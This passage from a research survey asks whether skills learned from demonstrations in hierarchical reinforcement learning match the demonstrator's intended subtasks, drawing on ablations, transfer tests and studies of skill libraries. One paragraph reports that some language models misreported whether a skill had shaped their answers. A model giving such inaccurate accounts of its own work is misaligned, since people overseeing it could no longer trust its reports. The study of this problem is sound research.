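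The skills also transfer well because the high-level policy makes up for what they lack. It observes the grid and the next item on the list. When the next item is a heart and the heart is in the upper right, the policy can learn to run the skill that goes to the upper right. If the heart is in the lower left in the next episode, it can choose another skill. The policy then locates the heart and the skill moves the agent there, but a transfer test scores the two together, so success does not show which of them locates the heart.

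In the arm environment, supplying the identity of each target during training raised the share of exact boundaries from 62.0% to 99.5%, so knowing the goals was almost enough to find the boundaries. The reverse did not hold in the grid world, where CompILE found the boundaries but not the goals.

### A test with a moved object

A direct test for goal match would keep the chosen code fixed and move the object. Suppose that the planner's next item is "pick up heart". The heart is in the upper right, a tree is in the lower left, and CompILE assigns this part of the demonstration to code 4. The test then has four steps:

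1. Run code 4 in the original scene and confirm that it picks up the heart.
2. Swap the heart and the tree, leaving the walls, the other objects and the agent's starting position as they were.
3. Run code 4 again. Neither CompILE's encoder nor the high-level policy may choose a new code.
4. Record which object the skill picks up, and repeat the procedure with other scenes and codes.

| Scene | Skill directed at hearts | Skill directed at the upper right |
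|---|---|---|
| Original | Picks up the heart | Picks up the heart |
| Heart and tree swapped | Picks up the heart, in the lower left | Picks up the tree, in the upper right |
| Heart moved, old place left empty | Picks up the heart | Unclear: may take a nearby object or wander |

The swap gives a clearer result than moving the heart because each kind of skill should pick up a specific object. Over many swapped scenes, a skill directed at hearts should pick up the heart nearly every time, and a skill directed at a place should almost never do so. A skill that chose among the six objects at random would pick up the heart about one time in six.

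The third step distinguishes this from an ordinary transfer test. If the high-level policy could choose again, it would switch to the code for the lower left and collect the heart, so both kinds of skill would pass. Because the objects were placed randomly to begin with, the swapped scenes are no less familiar than the originals, and a failure would be hard to blame on unfamiliar surroundings.

Boundary scores would not show the difference either, because after the swap an agent using the location skill still walks to an object, picks it up and stops. The skill ends at a sensible point, but the agent is holding the wrong object.

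CompILE's 1,000 random scenes are a looser version of this test, because the code stays fixed while everything else varies. The results suggest that most of CompILE's skills would pick up the tree. The robot policies that Zhou and colleagues tested failed in much the same way, reaching for where an object used to be.

### LOVE's boundaries and new tasks

CompILE's results come from one set of skills, so they cannot show whether skills with better boundaries transfer better. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared several sets in their own version of the same grid world. They used LOVE, the compression method that Li and colleagues later tested. Unlike CompILE, LOVE does not require the number of segments as input, only an upper limit on the number of different skills.

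Jiang and colleagues designed LOVE to fix a weakness in methods that only try to reproduce the demonstrations. A program can reproduce any demonstration perfectly with skills that each last one action, but these add nothing to the primitive actions that the agent already has. LOVE therefore also keeps down the amount of information needed to specify which skills the demonstrator ran:

code length = mean number of skills per demonstration × entropy of the skills

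Suppose collecting three objects takes 18 steps. Naming one of five equally common primitive actions at each step takes 18 × log₂ 5, or about 42 bits. If there are seven equally common skills, each of which consists of going to an object and picking it up, naming three of them takes 3 × log₂ 7, or about 8 bits. The description using skills is much shorter, as long as the skills still reproduce the planner's actions.

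The researchers gave 2,000 demonstrations, each with three objects, to LOVE and to versions of two methods that only try to reproduce the demonstrations, DDO (discovery of deep options) and VTA (variational temporal abstraction). At first, DDO and VTA ended a skill after nearly every action, so the researchers also tried them with the minimum skill length of three steps that LOVE uses during training. The table shows the boundary scores and the results on new tasks.

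| Skills | Boundary F1 | Three objects | Five objects, dense reward | Five objects, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 0.92 | Learned quickly | Learned quickly | Best average return 0.7 out of 1 |
| DDO with minimum length | 0.35 | About as good as LOVE | Learned, with over 8 times more steps | No reward |
| VTA with minimum length | 0.36 | No benefit | Never collected all five | No reward |

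A boundary F1 score of 0.35 is very low in this world. Cutting after every step scores 0.32, because it finds all the true boundaries and about a fifth of its cuts are right. DDO with a minimum length made roughly two cuts for every true boundary, and about a quarter of its cuts were right. Yet on new lists of three objects, its skills were about as useful as LOVE's.

The three-object test was easy in the sense introduced earlier, because skills that did not match the intended subtasks passed it. Its results alone gave no reason to think that LOVE had found the planner's subtasks and DDO had not. The five-object tests were harder and did distinguish the two methods.

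### Why badly cut skills pass the easy test

DDO's skills consistently moved the agent towards objects but stopped at seemingly random places. This probably helps exploration, since an agent that tries such skills spends much of its time near objects it might need to collect. It can then collect them with a few primitive actions or another skill.

VTA's skills show that the direction in which skills push the agent mattered more than where the boundaries between them fell. They scored as well as DDO's on boundaries, but they had no apparent structure and gave no benefit over having no skills. Li and colleagues found something similar in experiments with random macro-actions, where this direction made an enormous difference.

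Skills that stop early are at a much greater disadvantage on longer lists. Suppose an agent exploring with matching skills picks up the right next object one time in six, while one using skills like DDO's does so one time in twelve. With a sparse reward, the agent has to get every object right before it learns anything, so the chances for each object multiply.

| Objects on the list | Matching skills succeed once in | Skills that stop early succeed once in |
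|---|---|---|
| Three | 216 episodes | 1,728 episodes |
| Five | 7,776 episodes | 248,832 episodes |

In the sparse-reward experiments, Jiang and colleagues' agents gradually reduced their random exploration over 5 million steps, or about 100,000 full-length episodes. On these assumptions, both agents would find the three-object reward early in that period. Only the agent with matching skills would be likely to find the five-object reward, even though its skills were only twice as good as the other agent's at finding each object.

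With a dense reward, the chances do not multiply in this way, because the agent can learn to collect the first object before it has to find the second. That fits DDO's results, in which the agent eventually learned to collect five objects when it earned a reward for each one. Longer lists also leave fewer spare steps within the 50-step limit for correcting badly placed stops.

The results were similar in a three-dimensional version of the task, where the agent saw images instead of a grid. Each demonstration had two objects, while the new task had four and a sparse reward. LOVE's agent came close to the maximum return, while DDO's made progress but needed far more experience.

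Difficulty also matters in other environments. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, the benefits of skills outweighed their drawbacks only as the number of rooms in the task increased. With five rooms, the agent whose learned skills used a learned description of its surroundings earned a positive return on average. The agent whose learned skills used a description designed by an expert did not, and neither did the agent without skills.

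### What the harder test misses

The five-object tests favoured skills with the right boundaries but did not require the right goals. Jiang and colleagues counted which objects LOVE's skills picked up and found that each skill picked up every type about equally often. The skills differed mainly in direction. For example, one tended to pick up objects above the agent, while some others would go almost anywhere.

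LOVE's skills would therefore probably fail the moved-object test too. If the heart is above the agent and the researcher swaps it with a tree to the left, the skill for objects above will pick up the tree. CompILE's codes referred to places in the grid and LOVE's to directions from the agent, while the planner's list referred to neither places nor directions. An observer would have been wrong to treat success on the hardest transfer test as evidence that the skills matched the planner's goals.

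How closely LOVE's skills match the planner's goals depends on how one describes those goals. Every item on the list has the form "go to a certain object and pick it up", and LOVE's skills do go to objects and pick them up, wherever they are. This is much closer to the planner's goals than a fixed sequence of moves would be. The skills aren't tied to a particular type of object, but the high-level policy can select the type because it receives the list as input.

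Skills that respond to the state also seem necessary for finding the boundaries here. Jiang and colleagues compared LOVE with an earlier compression method whose skills, like macro-actions, do not respond to the state. The earlier method had a boundary F1 score of 0.48 and found only about a third of the true boundaries. The same sequence of moves rarely leads to an object in two different scenes, so skills of this kind cannot represent a whole subtask.

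Compression may even have led LOVE to ignore object types. Each item in the planner's list names one of ten types, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. But only six objects are present, so a code that uses the scene can identify the target with log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. LOVE used seven skills, which takes at most 2.8 bits per choice. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and directions may simply have been easier for the network to learn.

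If it is right, it qualifies the theoretical case for transfer as evidence, which was that intended subtasks recur across tasks and should therefore compress well. In this world the subtasks recurred, and compression found where they began and ended. But the planner's way of naming its goals was not the shortest description of what it did, so a program that looks for short descriptions would not necessarily adopt it.

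### Whether the two measures rank methods alike

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, LOVE was best at both recovering boundaries and learning new tasks. DDO and VTA had almost the same low boundary scores but very different results on new tasks, so a low boundary score was a weak predictor of whether the skills would be useful.

Subtask overlap and reward agree more closely in the Craftax results from Harvey and colleagues. Their method, HiSD, overlapped more with the labelled subtasks than CompILE did, and its skills also earned more reward. To give CompILE the best chance, the researchers supplied it with the planner's actions, the true order of the subtasks and the number of segments, none of which HiSD received. However, with only two methods, the rankings by overlap and reward could agree by chance half the time.

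Other work reports both kinds of result, but in ways that make the rankings hard to compare. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, define subtasks more carefully. In their view, a subgoal explains why an agent's actions go together. For example, someone at a crossroads might turn left or right, and their location alone does not determine which, so the two choices must belong to different subtasks. Their method searches for the smallest set of recurring patterns that removes this kind of ambiguity.

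They measured boundary recovery on artificial sequences of colours, where each colour lasts for three steps. Their method had an F1 score of 0.99, against about 0.9 for LOVE and 0.8 for VTA. The comparison is uneven because they took LOVE's scores from Jiang and colleagues, who had used images, while their method received a single number for each colour. They also gave their method the true number of subtasks. Jiang and colleagues report that LOVE reached 0.99 on one of the two kinds of sequence when it adjusted the weight on compression automatically.

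Qiu and colleagues tested transfer in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm operates objects such as a microwave and a kettle. They compared their method with three others, and theirs learned the new tasks best. It also came first in the boundary test, but that test included none of these three methods, so the experiments cannot show whether a competing method with worse boundaries would also have transferred worse.

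The kitchen tasks also required little recombination. One demonstrated task was to move the kettle, turn on the bottom burner, turn on the top burner and open the sliding cabinet. The other was to open the microwave, turn on the same two burners and open the hinged cabinet. One of the new tasks was to move the kettle, turn on the two burners and open the hinged cabinet.

An agent could in principle solve this with two skills cut in the wrong place. It would follow the first demonstration until halfway through turning on the top burner, then follow the second demonstration to the end. An agent could also solve the longer test, which had five subtasks, with a single join of this kind. Success on that test shows that the skills generalise to a new sequence, but skills cut in the wrong places might have generalised too.

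*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* uses 71 demonstrations from the same kitchen. Its method, LOKI, is given the overall task each demonstration performs and makes all demonstrations of a task follow the same sequence of skills. LOKI's learned stopping rule was 93.7% accurate with a margin of four steps around the true boundary. The researchers did not score the other methods on this measure, so it can't be used to compare them with LOKI.

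The experiments with LOKI compared how well each method predicted the next step on demonstrations it had not seen. LOKI's average error was about 7, against 10.6 and 12.9 for two other methods with skills. The lowest error, 2.1, came from a policy that imitated the demonstrations without any skills, so this measure is a poor test of whether skills match intended subtasks.

The researchers also report that LOKI's skills solved an unseen task when run in sequence, but they give no success rate or comparison. LOKI follows a fixed sequence of skills for each task, so its agent does not have to discover which skill to use next, and the result does not show that the skills help it learn a new task faster.

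Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, tested recovery and transfer in separate environments. Their method adds skills during training as long as they are useful, so the number of skills doesn't have to be set in advance. They first tried it on a toy task in which an agent receives a message and must repeat it four steps later. The task needs one skill for each possible message, and the method found about the right number.

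They then tested transfer on Atari video games, using demonstrations from a trained neural network. The skills usually helped a new agent more than those from DDO or CompILE, but no one knows what subtasks, if any, the network was pursuing. The method includes a term that encourages it to use all its skills equally. Removing this term badly hurt performance in the toy task, where the number of skills was known, but mattered much less in the Atari games, which suggests that the two measures respond to different things.

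The intended segmentation sometimes does best for a reason unrelated to intention. *RDD* (2025) compares ways of cutting robot demonstrations into segments by how often the robot then succeeds. It treats an expert's rule as the upper bound, and its own automatic method came within 0.2% of that. But the expert's rule had also produced the training segments, which the automatic method is designed to match so that the planner gives instructions the robot's lower-level policy can carry out. The expert's cuts may have worked best because the rest of the system was trained on segments cut by the same rule.

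Program synthesis, in which a system writes a program from examples of what the program should do, provides a clearer case of success without finding the intended subtasks. *Shedding Light in Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (2025) analyses ExeDec, a system that breaks each problem into subtasks and solves them one after another. The test problems have known decompositions, but for most of the problems ExeDec solved, it used a different one. ExeDec does not learn from a demonstrator as CompILE and LOVE do, but its results show that success can constrain the choice of subtasks only weakly.

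Across these experiments, the method with the best recovery often also has the best transfer. This may be partly because researchers usually introduce a method with tests on which it does well. A better check would try many sets of skills, some closer to the intended subtasks than others, on the same new tasks and measure how well the match predicts the gain. Jiang and colleagues come closest to this, and their results suggest that the strength of this relationship depends heavily on task difficulty.

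### From scripted demonstrators to people

A planner that follows a list of subtasks is a much simpler demonstrator than a person, because it finishes one subtask before starting the next, takes the shortest path and never changes its plan. A program that divides the recording into consecutive segments can therefore represent all of the planner's intended subtasks. It could not do the same for the cooks Perrett and colleagues recorded, who interleaved their subtasks. Good boundary scores in the grid world therefore do not show that the same methods would find a person's subtasks.

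The ambiguity in the lists of visits would also be harder to resolve in recordings of people. When the planner walks over a tree on its way to a heart, researchers can see from the list that the tree was irrelevant. If a person picks up a cup on the way to the sink, the recording alone does not show whether moving the cup was a subtask, a habit or an afterthought.

Goal match may also be harder to establish in recordings of people. The grid world puts objects in random places, so the demonstrations contain plenty of evidence that the planner goes to hearts wherever they are. CompILE and LOVE still learned skills organised by location or direction. People usually keep the kettle in the same place, so "go to the kettle" and "go to the left end of the counter" are almost impossible to tell apart in a recording.

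The simulated kitchen used by Qiu and colleagues and by LOKI is closer to this situation because its demonstrations come from people. Its labels identify which object the robot arm was operating at each moment, but they do not show whether the person thought of the two burners as separate subtasks or as a single subtask, turning on the stove.

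## Ablation experiments on what produces the gain

The experiments with known subtasks mostly compared whole methods. LOVE's skills had better boundaries than DDO's and transferred better, but the two methods also differed in their training and in what their skills did. An ablation changes one component and keeps the rest the same, so it can show more precisely where a gain comes from.

Ablations need to show that the skills cause the gain before they can show which property of the skills causes it. An agent with skills has often also had demonstrations, extra training or extra computing time, any of which could cause the gain. Even if the skills are the cause, they might help because they last many steps, push the agent towards useful objects, or match the demonstrator's subtasks.

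Suppose an agent with the skills "fill the kettle" and "boil the water" learns to make coffee faster than an agent that learned from the same recordings but has no skills. The skills then probably caused the gain. To show that their match with the person's subtasks caused it, a researcher would have to break the match and change nothing else, for instance by making each skill start and stop halfway through a subtask. If the agent learned just as quickly with those skills, the match did not cause the gain.

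### A frozen model with a learned switch

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) ran an unusually detailed set of ablations in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They used two worlds in which an agent has to visit coloured cells in a given order. One is a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours and a few walls. In the other, the agent is a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") that walks by controlling the torque at each of its eight joints.

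In the grid, each intended subtask is to visit two colours one after the other, and there are four such pairs. For the ant, each subtask is to visit one of four colours. Every demonstration consists of three subtasks. The recordings contain observations and actions but no rewards or subtask labels.

The method starts with a base model, a sequence model similar to those behind language models, that learns to predict the next action from everything recorded so far. Knowing the demonstrator's current goal makes this easier, and the base model learns information about that goal. In the grid world, a linear classifier could identify the current subtask about half the time from the activations in the model's deeper layers (the numbers one layer passes to the next).

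The researchers then froze the base model, so that its weights no longer changed, and trained a second network to steer it. At every step, this network takes the activations e halfway through the base model and adjusts them:

new e = e + U × e

The matrix U is computed from a code of eight numbers, z. While z stays the same, the base model keeps pursuing the same thing, so each code acts as a skill. A learned switch, β, determines when the code changes:

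new z = β × proposed z + (1 − β) × old z

The agent starts a new skill when β is 1 and continues with its current one when β is 0. The model is trained to predict the demonstrator's actions as well as possible, with a penalty on the amount of information in the proposed codes. The part that proposes codes sees the whole recording, because the first few steps towards red may look the same as the first few steps towards green. The switch sees only the past, so it can also run in a new task.

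In a new task, a high-level policy trained by reinforcement learning picks the codes instead. After each pick, the base model acts until the switch fires, and then the policy picks again.

### How well the skills matched

With the frozen base model, β settled close to 0 or 1 and rose to 1 when the demonstrator switched subtasks. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting segmentation essentially perfect. They support this with example recordings and a wider comparison in which they judged the alignment by hand, so there is no F1 score to compare with LOVE's.

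Training the two networks together removed the alignment between the switch and the subtasks. At most strengths of the information penalty, the switch fired only once, at the start of the recording. With the frozen model, there was a point where allowing the codes slightly more information suddenly made the actions much easier to predict, and the switch lined up with the subtasks there. Because of this jump, which did not occur with joint training, a wide range of penalties led to the aligned solution.

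The researchers also tested goal match in the ant world, with a test much like the moved-object test proposed earlier. They recorded which codes were active when the ant reached a colour, then imposed the same codes 30 steps into episodes with other layouts. The ant reached the intended colour 36% of the time with the imposed codes, up from 23% without them. In a harder version, the ant had to go from one colour to another that never directly followed it in the demonstrations, and imposing the code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

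A code that stood for a fixed place would probably not produce these increases, so the codes do carry information about colours. But the ant still missed the intended colour in most attempts. Some of these failures may come from the random sampling the researchers used when collecting the codes. The evidence for goal match is therefore weaker than the evidence for boundary match, and there is no corresponding test of the jointly trained version.

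### Transfer to longer, recombined tasks

The new tasks had a sparse reward and were longer than the demonstrations, with six subtasks in the grid and four for the ant. The grid task was A, B, C, D, A, B, where each letter stands for one of the four pairs of colours. The demonstrations contained none of the transitions in this sequence (A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A) and none of those in the ant's new task.

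This tests recombination much more strictly than the simulated kitchen does, because a skill that ran from the middle of one subtask to the middle of the next would tend to take the agent to the wrong colour, which ends the episode.

The researchers ran each method 30 times, using ten base models with three training runs for each.

| Version | Base model | When the skill changes | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
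| Full method | Frozen | When the subtask changes | Learned |
| Switch forced on | Frozen | At every step | Began well but did not improve |
| Networks trained together | Trained further or from scratch | Usually once, at the start | Success stayed near zero |
| CompILE | Trained further | At boundaries CompILE learns | Not learned |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trained further | No skills | Not learned |

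Only the full method learned the tasks within a million episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning started from the same pretrained base model, but that model had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a new task by sampling its own actions. A million episodes would therefore produce roughly one success, which is far too little to learn from.

The version with the switch forced on could pick a new code at every step. At first it succeeded more often than ordinary reinforcement learning, though the difference is visible only on a logarithmic scale. It then failed to build on these early successes. The single reward at the end of a grid episode had to be spread over up to 100 choices, whereas the full method made only about one choice per subtask. Longer skills therefore helped with credit assignment as well as exploration.

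In Liu and Jing's four-room grid, by contrast, one-step options helped almost as much as longer ones, because they only had to stop the agent from getting stuck. So whether an option's length matters seems to depend on what was limiting the agent.

### What these ablations isolate

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, which shows that pretraining on the demonstrations was not enough to produce the gain. The gain also required something that the second network added, which is good evidence that the skills caused it.

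The evidence that the skills' match to the subtasks caused the gain is less direct. Only the version whose switch followed the subtasks learned the new tasks, but each version that failed also differed from the full method in other ways.

Joint training changes the base model as well as the boundaries. In the grid world, the jointly trained version started from random weights, so it skipped pretraining. In the ant world, it started from the pretrained weights, according to the appendix, and then changed them. Its codes also had to steer a different model. Any of these changes could have hurt transfer.

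An agent that chooses one skill at the start and keeps it for the whole episode can hardly carry out four subtasks in a new order. Its failure shows that an agent needs several reusable skills, but gives little evidence about where one skill should end and the next begin.

Forcing the switch on is a cleaner ablation because it leaves the base model frozen, but it removes both the skills' match to the subtasks and their duration. Skills that lasted ten steps but stopped in the wrong places might also have solved the credit-assignment problem. The comparison with CompILE is even harder to interpret because the researchers adapted it to their own architecture and did not report how well its boundaries matched the subtasks in these worlds.

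These results suggest that skills that don't match the intended subtasks rarely produce a gain on this test, which would raise the likelihood ratio in favor of a match when a gain does appear. But the unmatched skills were extreme cases that lasted either one step or the whole episode. The results are therefore weak evidence about skills like DDO's, which lasted several steps but stopped in odd places.

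A better ablation would keep the frozen base model and the learned codes but make the switch fire a few steps late, or at regular intervals with the same average spacing. Each agent would then have the same number of skills, of about the same length. If success fell as the switches moved away from the true boundaries, matching those boundaries would be the likely cause of the gain.

The researchers could also have compared different degrees of alignment within one method. They trained the second network at seven strengths of the information penalty, which affects how well the switch aligns, and reported results for the setting that learned the new tasks best. Transfer scores and a measure of alignment for all seven settings would show whether partial alignment brings a partial gain.

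Kobayashi and colleagues also removed the randomness from the demonstrators' actions before training the second network, because they had found that it compressed behaviour into skills better as the demonstrations got closer to optimal. The close alignment may therefore not carry over to demonstrations recorded from people.

### Exploration as a rival explanation

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* that the main benefit of hierarchy is better exploration. They studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze, push an obstacle aside or push a block to a target. Agents with a high-level policy did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

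In the researchers' best hierarchical agent, a higher-level policy chose a new goal position every ten steps, and a lower-level policy tried to reach it. Such an agent might do better because it gathers more useful experience or because it learns more easily from the experience it has. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained an ordinary agent alongside the hierarchical one, drawing 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own.

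With this help, the ordinary agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one in three of the tasks and slightly worse in the simple maze. It had to learn from the rewards of several steps at a time, which an agent can do without skills. Choosing among meaningful goals therefore gave little advantage in learning itself.

Nachum and colleagues then tried to reproduce the exploration without a hierarchy. In one method, they trained five ordinary agents to earn the reward and let a randomly chosen one act for several steps at a time. In another, they switched at random between an agent that pursued the reward and an agent that moved towards random goals. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Keeping the same agent for several steps usually worked better than switching at every step.

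Five agents that took turns at random performed about as well as an elaborate hierarchy, though they had no subtasks in common with any demonstrator. On tasks like these, a gain is likely even when the learned skills don't match the demonstrator's intended subtasks, which makes the gain weaker evidence of a match.

The study is limited as evidence about demonstrations because its hierarchies were learned from reward, so there was no demonstrator whose intentions they could match. The researchers also note that they did not evaluate transfer to other tasks, where hierarchy might have further benefits.

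Later work by Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama and by Liu and Jing also points to exploration as an important benefit of skills. But better exploration was not enough in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment, which had a sparse reward and a long sequence of subtasks. The forced-switch version found rewards early and still did not learn.

### Whether agents use their skills at all

An agent may also barely use the skills that are credited with its gain. The clearest evidence comes from studies of language-model agents that keep libraries of skills as text, program code or mathematical results. These skills do not come from human demonstrations. Models mostly write them while working on problems, so there are no demonstrator's subtasks for them to match. But the studies still show how an agent with a skill library can do better for reasons other than using the skills.

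Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two such systems in *Library Learning Doesn't*. One, LEGO-Prover, writes computer-checked proofs and stores lemmas (smaller results that can help prove larger ones) for later use. According to its published logs, it learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the final step of a successful attempt. Exactly one appeared word for word in the solutions to two problems.

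The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions to solve mathematics questions. In a test on 3,201 questions, it successfully reused a function from its library three times. Of the two functions it reused, one checked whether a number was prime and the other whether it was a perfect square.

The researchers then removed reuse by stopping TroVE from importing anything from its library, but still allowed it 15 attempts at each question, from which it chose the most common answer. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including number theory, where it went from 25.8% to 29.0%. TroVE's reported advantage probably came from making many attempts and comparing them.

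An ablation of LEGO-Prover gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass between problems. The system solved only one fewer problem. This result is weaker because the test covered just 12 problems, which offer few chances for reuse.

A lemma might also help without being copied, if the model adapts it as an example. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) checked for this with three language models by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared in the proofs. LEGO-Prover used the lemmas it retrieved when working on a single problem, but those lemmas were no more likely than others from its library to resemble parts of two different solutions. The retrieved lemmas helped to break up individual problems and were too specific to help with others.

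Even so, LEGO-Prover beat a simpler method, Draft-Sketch-Prove, with two of the three models when both methods had the same number of attempts. The comparison favoured LEGO-Prover because each of its attempts took about 6 to 14 times as much computation. The table shows the share of problems solved before and after the researchers corrected for the difference in computation.

| Language model | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computation |
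|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (all problems) | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o (a fifth of the problems) | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini (a tenth of the problems) | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

The apparent gain from TroVE's library vanished once both methods had the same computing budget, so higher accuracy is poor evidence that an agent is reusing anything. The results do not show that skill libraries never work. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may reuse their work more. The researchers also suspect that the mathematics questions they gave TroVE had too little in common for its library to be useful.

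### Placebos and randomly chosen skills

Newer agents often load skills as files of written instructions. In *EvoSkill*, Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) developed such a skill on one set of web-search questions and tested it on another. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8% on a sample of 128 questions. The skill's instructions were to search exhaustively before answering, so it may have helped partly by making the agent do more work. Comparing the agent with and without the skill cannot separate the effect of extra work from the value of the specific procedure.

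*SkillCenter* (2026) compared skills that a keyword search had retrieved for each task with a placebo, irrelevant skills of the same length. The retrieved skills never did better than the irrelevant ones or no skills at all. In a separate test, giving agents the one skill they needed was decisive only when they lacked the relevant knowledge.

Skills can also affect an agent that never opens them. In an example from *The Regression Tax* (2026), an agent correctly calculated an average customs-duty rate as about 37.7%. With any of three skill libraries installed, it answered 38.757% instead, although it had read only the skills' short descriptions. Someone comparing agents with and without the library would have blamed this error on skills that the agent did not use.

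Agents do not reliably report whether a skill affected their answers. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models answer logic and mathematics problems with and without a skill, then asked whether they had used it. Some models reported using skills whose removal left the answer unchanged, and some failed to mention skills that had changed it, so only the comparison showed whether the answer depended on the skill.

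Well-chosen skills can improve performance. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which human-selected skills raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points across 87 tasks. Skills that the models wrote for themselves did not produce a comparable gain, and scores on 13 tasks were lower with skills than without.

Once researchers have shown that the skills matter, they can test a property such as how well each skill fits the problem. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE*, trained a language model on mathematics problems while it summarised its successful solutions into a library of short skills. The model selected a skill from this library for each new problem. In one ablation, it used a randomly selected skill instead.

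On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 54.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 55.1% with random skills and 56.4% with the full system, so random selection kept almost half of the gain. It may have kept more on Omni-MATH, a much larger set of olympiad problems, where the model scored 23.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.3% with random skills. The full system scored 26.8% there in the main results and 28.0% in the ablation table, so random selection kept roughly 60% to 80% of the gain. The AIME figures are also imprecise, because the competition has only 30 problems and each is worth more than three percentage points.

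Part of the gain came from the reward. The model earned two points for a correct answer with a skill and one point for a correct answer without one. When the researchers removed this bonus, the share of attempts that used a skill fell from 73% to 31%, and the AIME score fell to 54.7%, below the score with random skills. If training rewards the agent for using a skill, frequent use is therefore weak evidence that the skill is useful.

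The randomly selected skills were still sensible mathematical advice, such as checking cases one by one or looking for symmetry, but they were no longer matched to the problem. An ablation of intended subtasks would similarly need to keep the agent's behaviour competent while disrupting only its correspondence to what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

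## Experiments with skills cut without regard to subtasks

In Kobayashi and colleagues' ablations, the skills that did not match the subtasks lasted either one step or a whole episode, so their failure is weak evidence about skills of more ordinary length. Methods that cut recorded behaviour into pieces of equal length, without trying to find subtask boundaries, provide better evidence. If such skills help on a new task, matching boundaries cannot be the reason. How often these methods produce gains is therefore a rough estimate of how often a gain occurs without a match, and the higher that probability is, the weaker a gain is as evidence of a match.

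### Fixed-length skills in SPiRL

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, introduced an early method of this kind, SPiRL. It has four steps:

1. Take pieces of H consecutive actions, starting at random points in the recordings.
2. Train one network to compress each piece into a code of ten numbers, and another to turn the code back into actions. Each code is a skill.
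3. Train a third network, the skill prior, to guess from the current state which codes are likely to come next in the recordings.
4. On a new task, let a high-level policy choose a code every H steps. It earns the task's reward, minus a penalty for straying from the prior's guesses.

The high-level policy therefore maximises the expected total of

reward over H steps − α × D(policy, prior)

where D measures how far the policy's probabilities for the codes differ from the prior's, and α sets the size of the penalty.

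The network that turns codes into actions does not take the state as input, so each skill is a macro-action. When Pertsch and colleagues added the state as an input, learning on new tasks did not improve and sometimes got worse.

SPiRL was tested on three tasks. In the maze the reward was sparse, while in the other two the agent also earned rewards for partial progress.

| Task | Recordings | New task | Result |
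|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85,000 routes through small mazes, by a planner | Reach a distant goal in a maze four times as large | Only SPiRL reached the goal |
| Block stacking | 37,000 sequences with five blocks, by a noisy script | Stack as many of eleven blocks as possible | 3.5 blocks, against 1.5 for the best alternative |
| Kitchen | 400 sequences, by people controlling a robot arm | Four familiar operations in an unseen order | All four in an example run, against two and one for two alternatives |

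The alternatives show that SPiRL needed both the multi-step skills and the prior. An agent with the same skills but no prior did no better than one learning from scratch, because there were too many skills to try at random. An agent with a prior over single actions instead of skills did about as well as one that imitated the recordings, and it failed the longer tasks.

In the kitchen, a random piece could begin halfway through moving the kettle or continue into the next operation. The theory of skills gave a reason to expect such pieces to make learning harder. In the errand example, five skills cut in the wrong places doubled the learning difficulty because they rarely applied. SPiRL avoids this problem by keeping pieces cut at every possible point and using the prior to select the few that suit the current state.

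The length of the pieces still mattered. On block stacking, very short pieces gave the agent too little persistence, while very long ones slowed learning because there are more distinct long pieces than short ones, and so more skills to explore. The best length balanced these two effects and does not indicate how long a typical subtask is.

SPiRL also tolerated poor recordings. The agent still stacked 2.0 blocks when half of the block-stacking data came from random actions, but this fell to 1.0 when three quarters of the data did. The experiments didn't include an agent whose skills matched the subtasks, so they don't show whether matching skills would have done better.

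### How often unmatched skills produce a gain

The skills in *OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) are again fixed-length pieces, each with a code, but they respond to the state while they run. In the main tests, the learner had to learn a task from a fixed set of recordings, with no further trial and error. The skills helped there too, so better exploration cannot explain the gain. Ajay and colleagues attribute it to making fewer decisions, which reduces the accumulation of errors, and to staying close to the recorded behaviour.

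In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) later used OPAL as a baseline in a standard transfer test. They learned skills from recordings in one maze and gave them to agents in mazes with other layouts, with a sparse reward for reaching a goal. The ten settings differed in the agent (a moving point or a four-legged robot), the size of the maze and the type of recordings. On average, agents without skills succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, and agents with OPAL's skills succeeded in 44%.

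OPAL's skills produced a clear gain in six of the ten settings. In the four settings where the robot had recordings from a reasonably competent demonstrator, they raised success from about 2% or less to around 90% or more, even though the high-level policy chose a new skill every four steps. With recordings of aimless exploration, they produced almost no gain.

Six out of ten matches the 0.6 assumed for the easy test in the Bayesian example only by coincidence, since the ten settings are closely related and the researchers picked them for other reasons. But the result shows that 0.6 is not an unreasonably high guess when the baseline has no skills.

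### Action chunks

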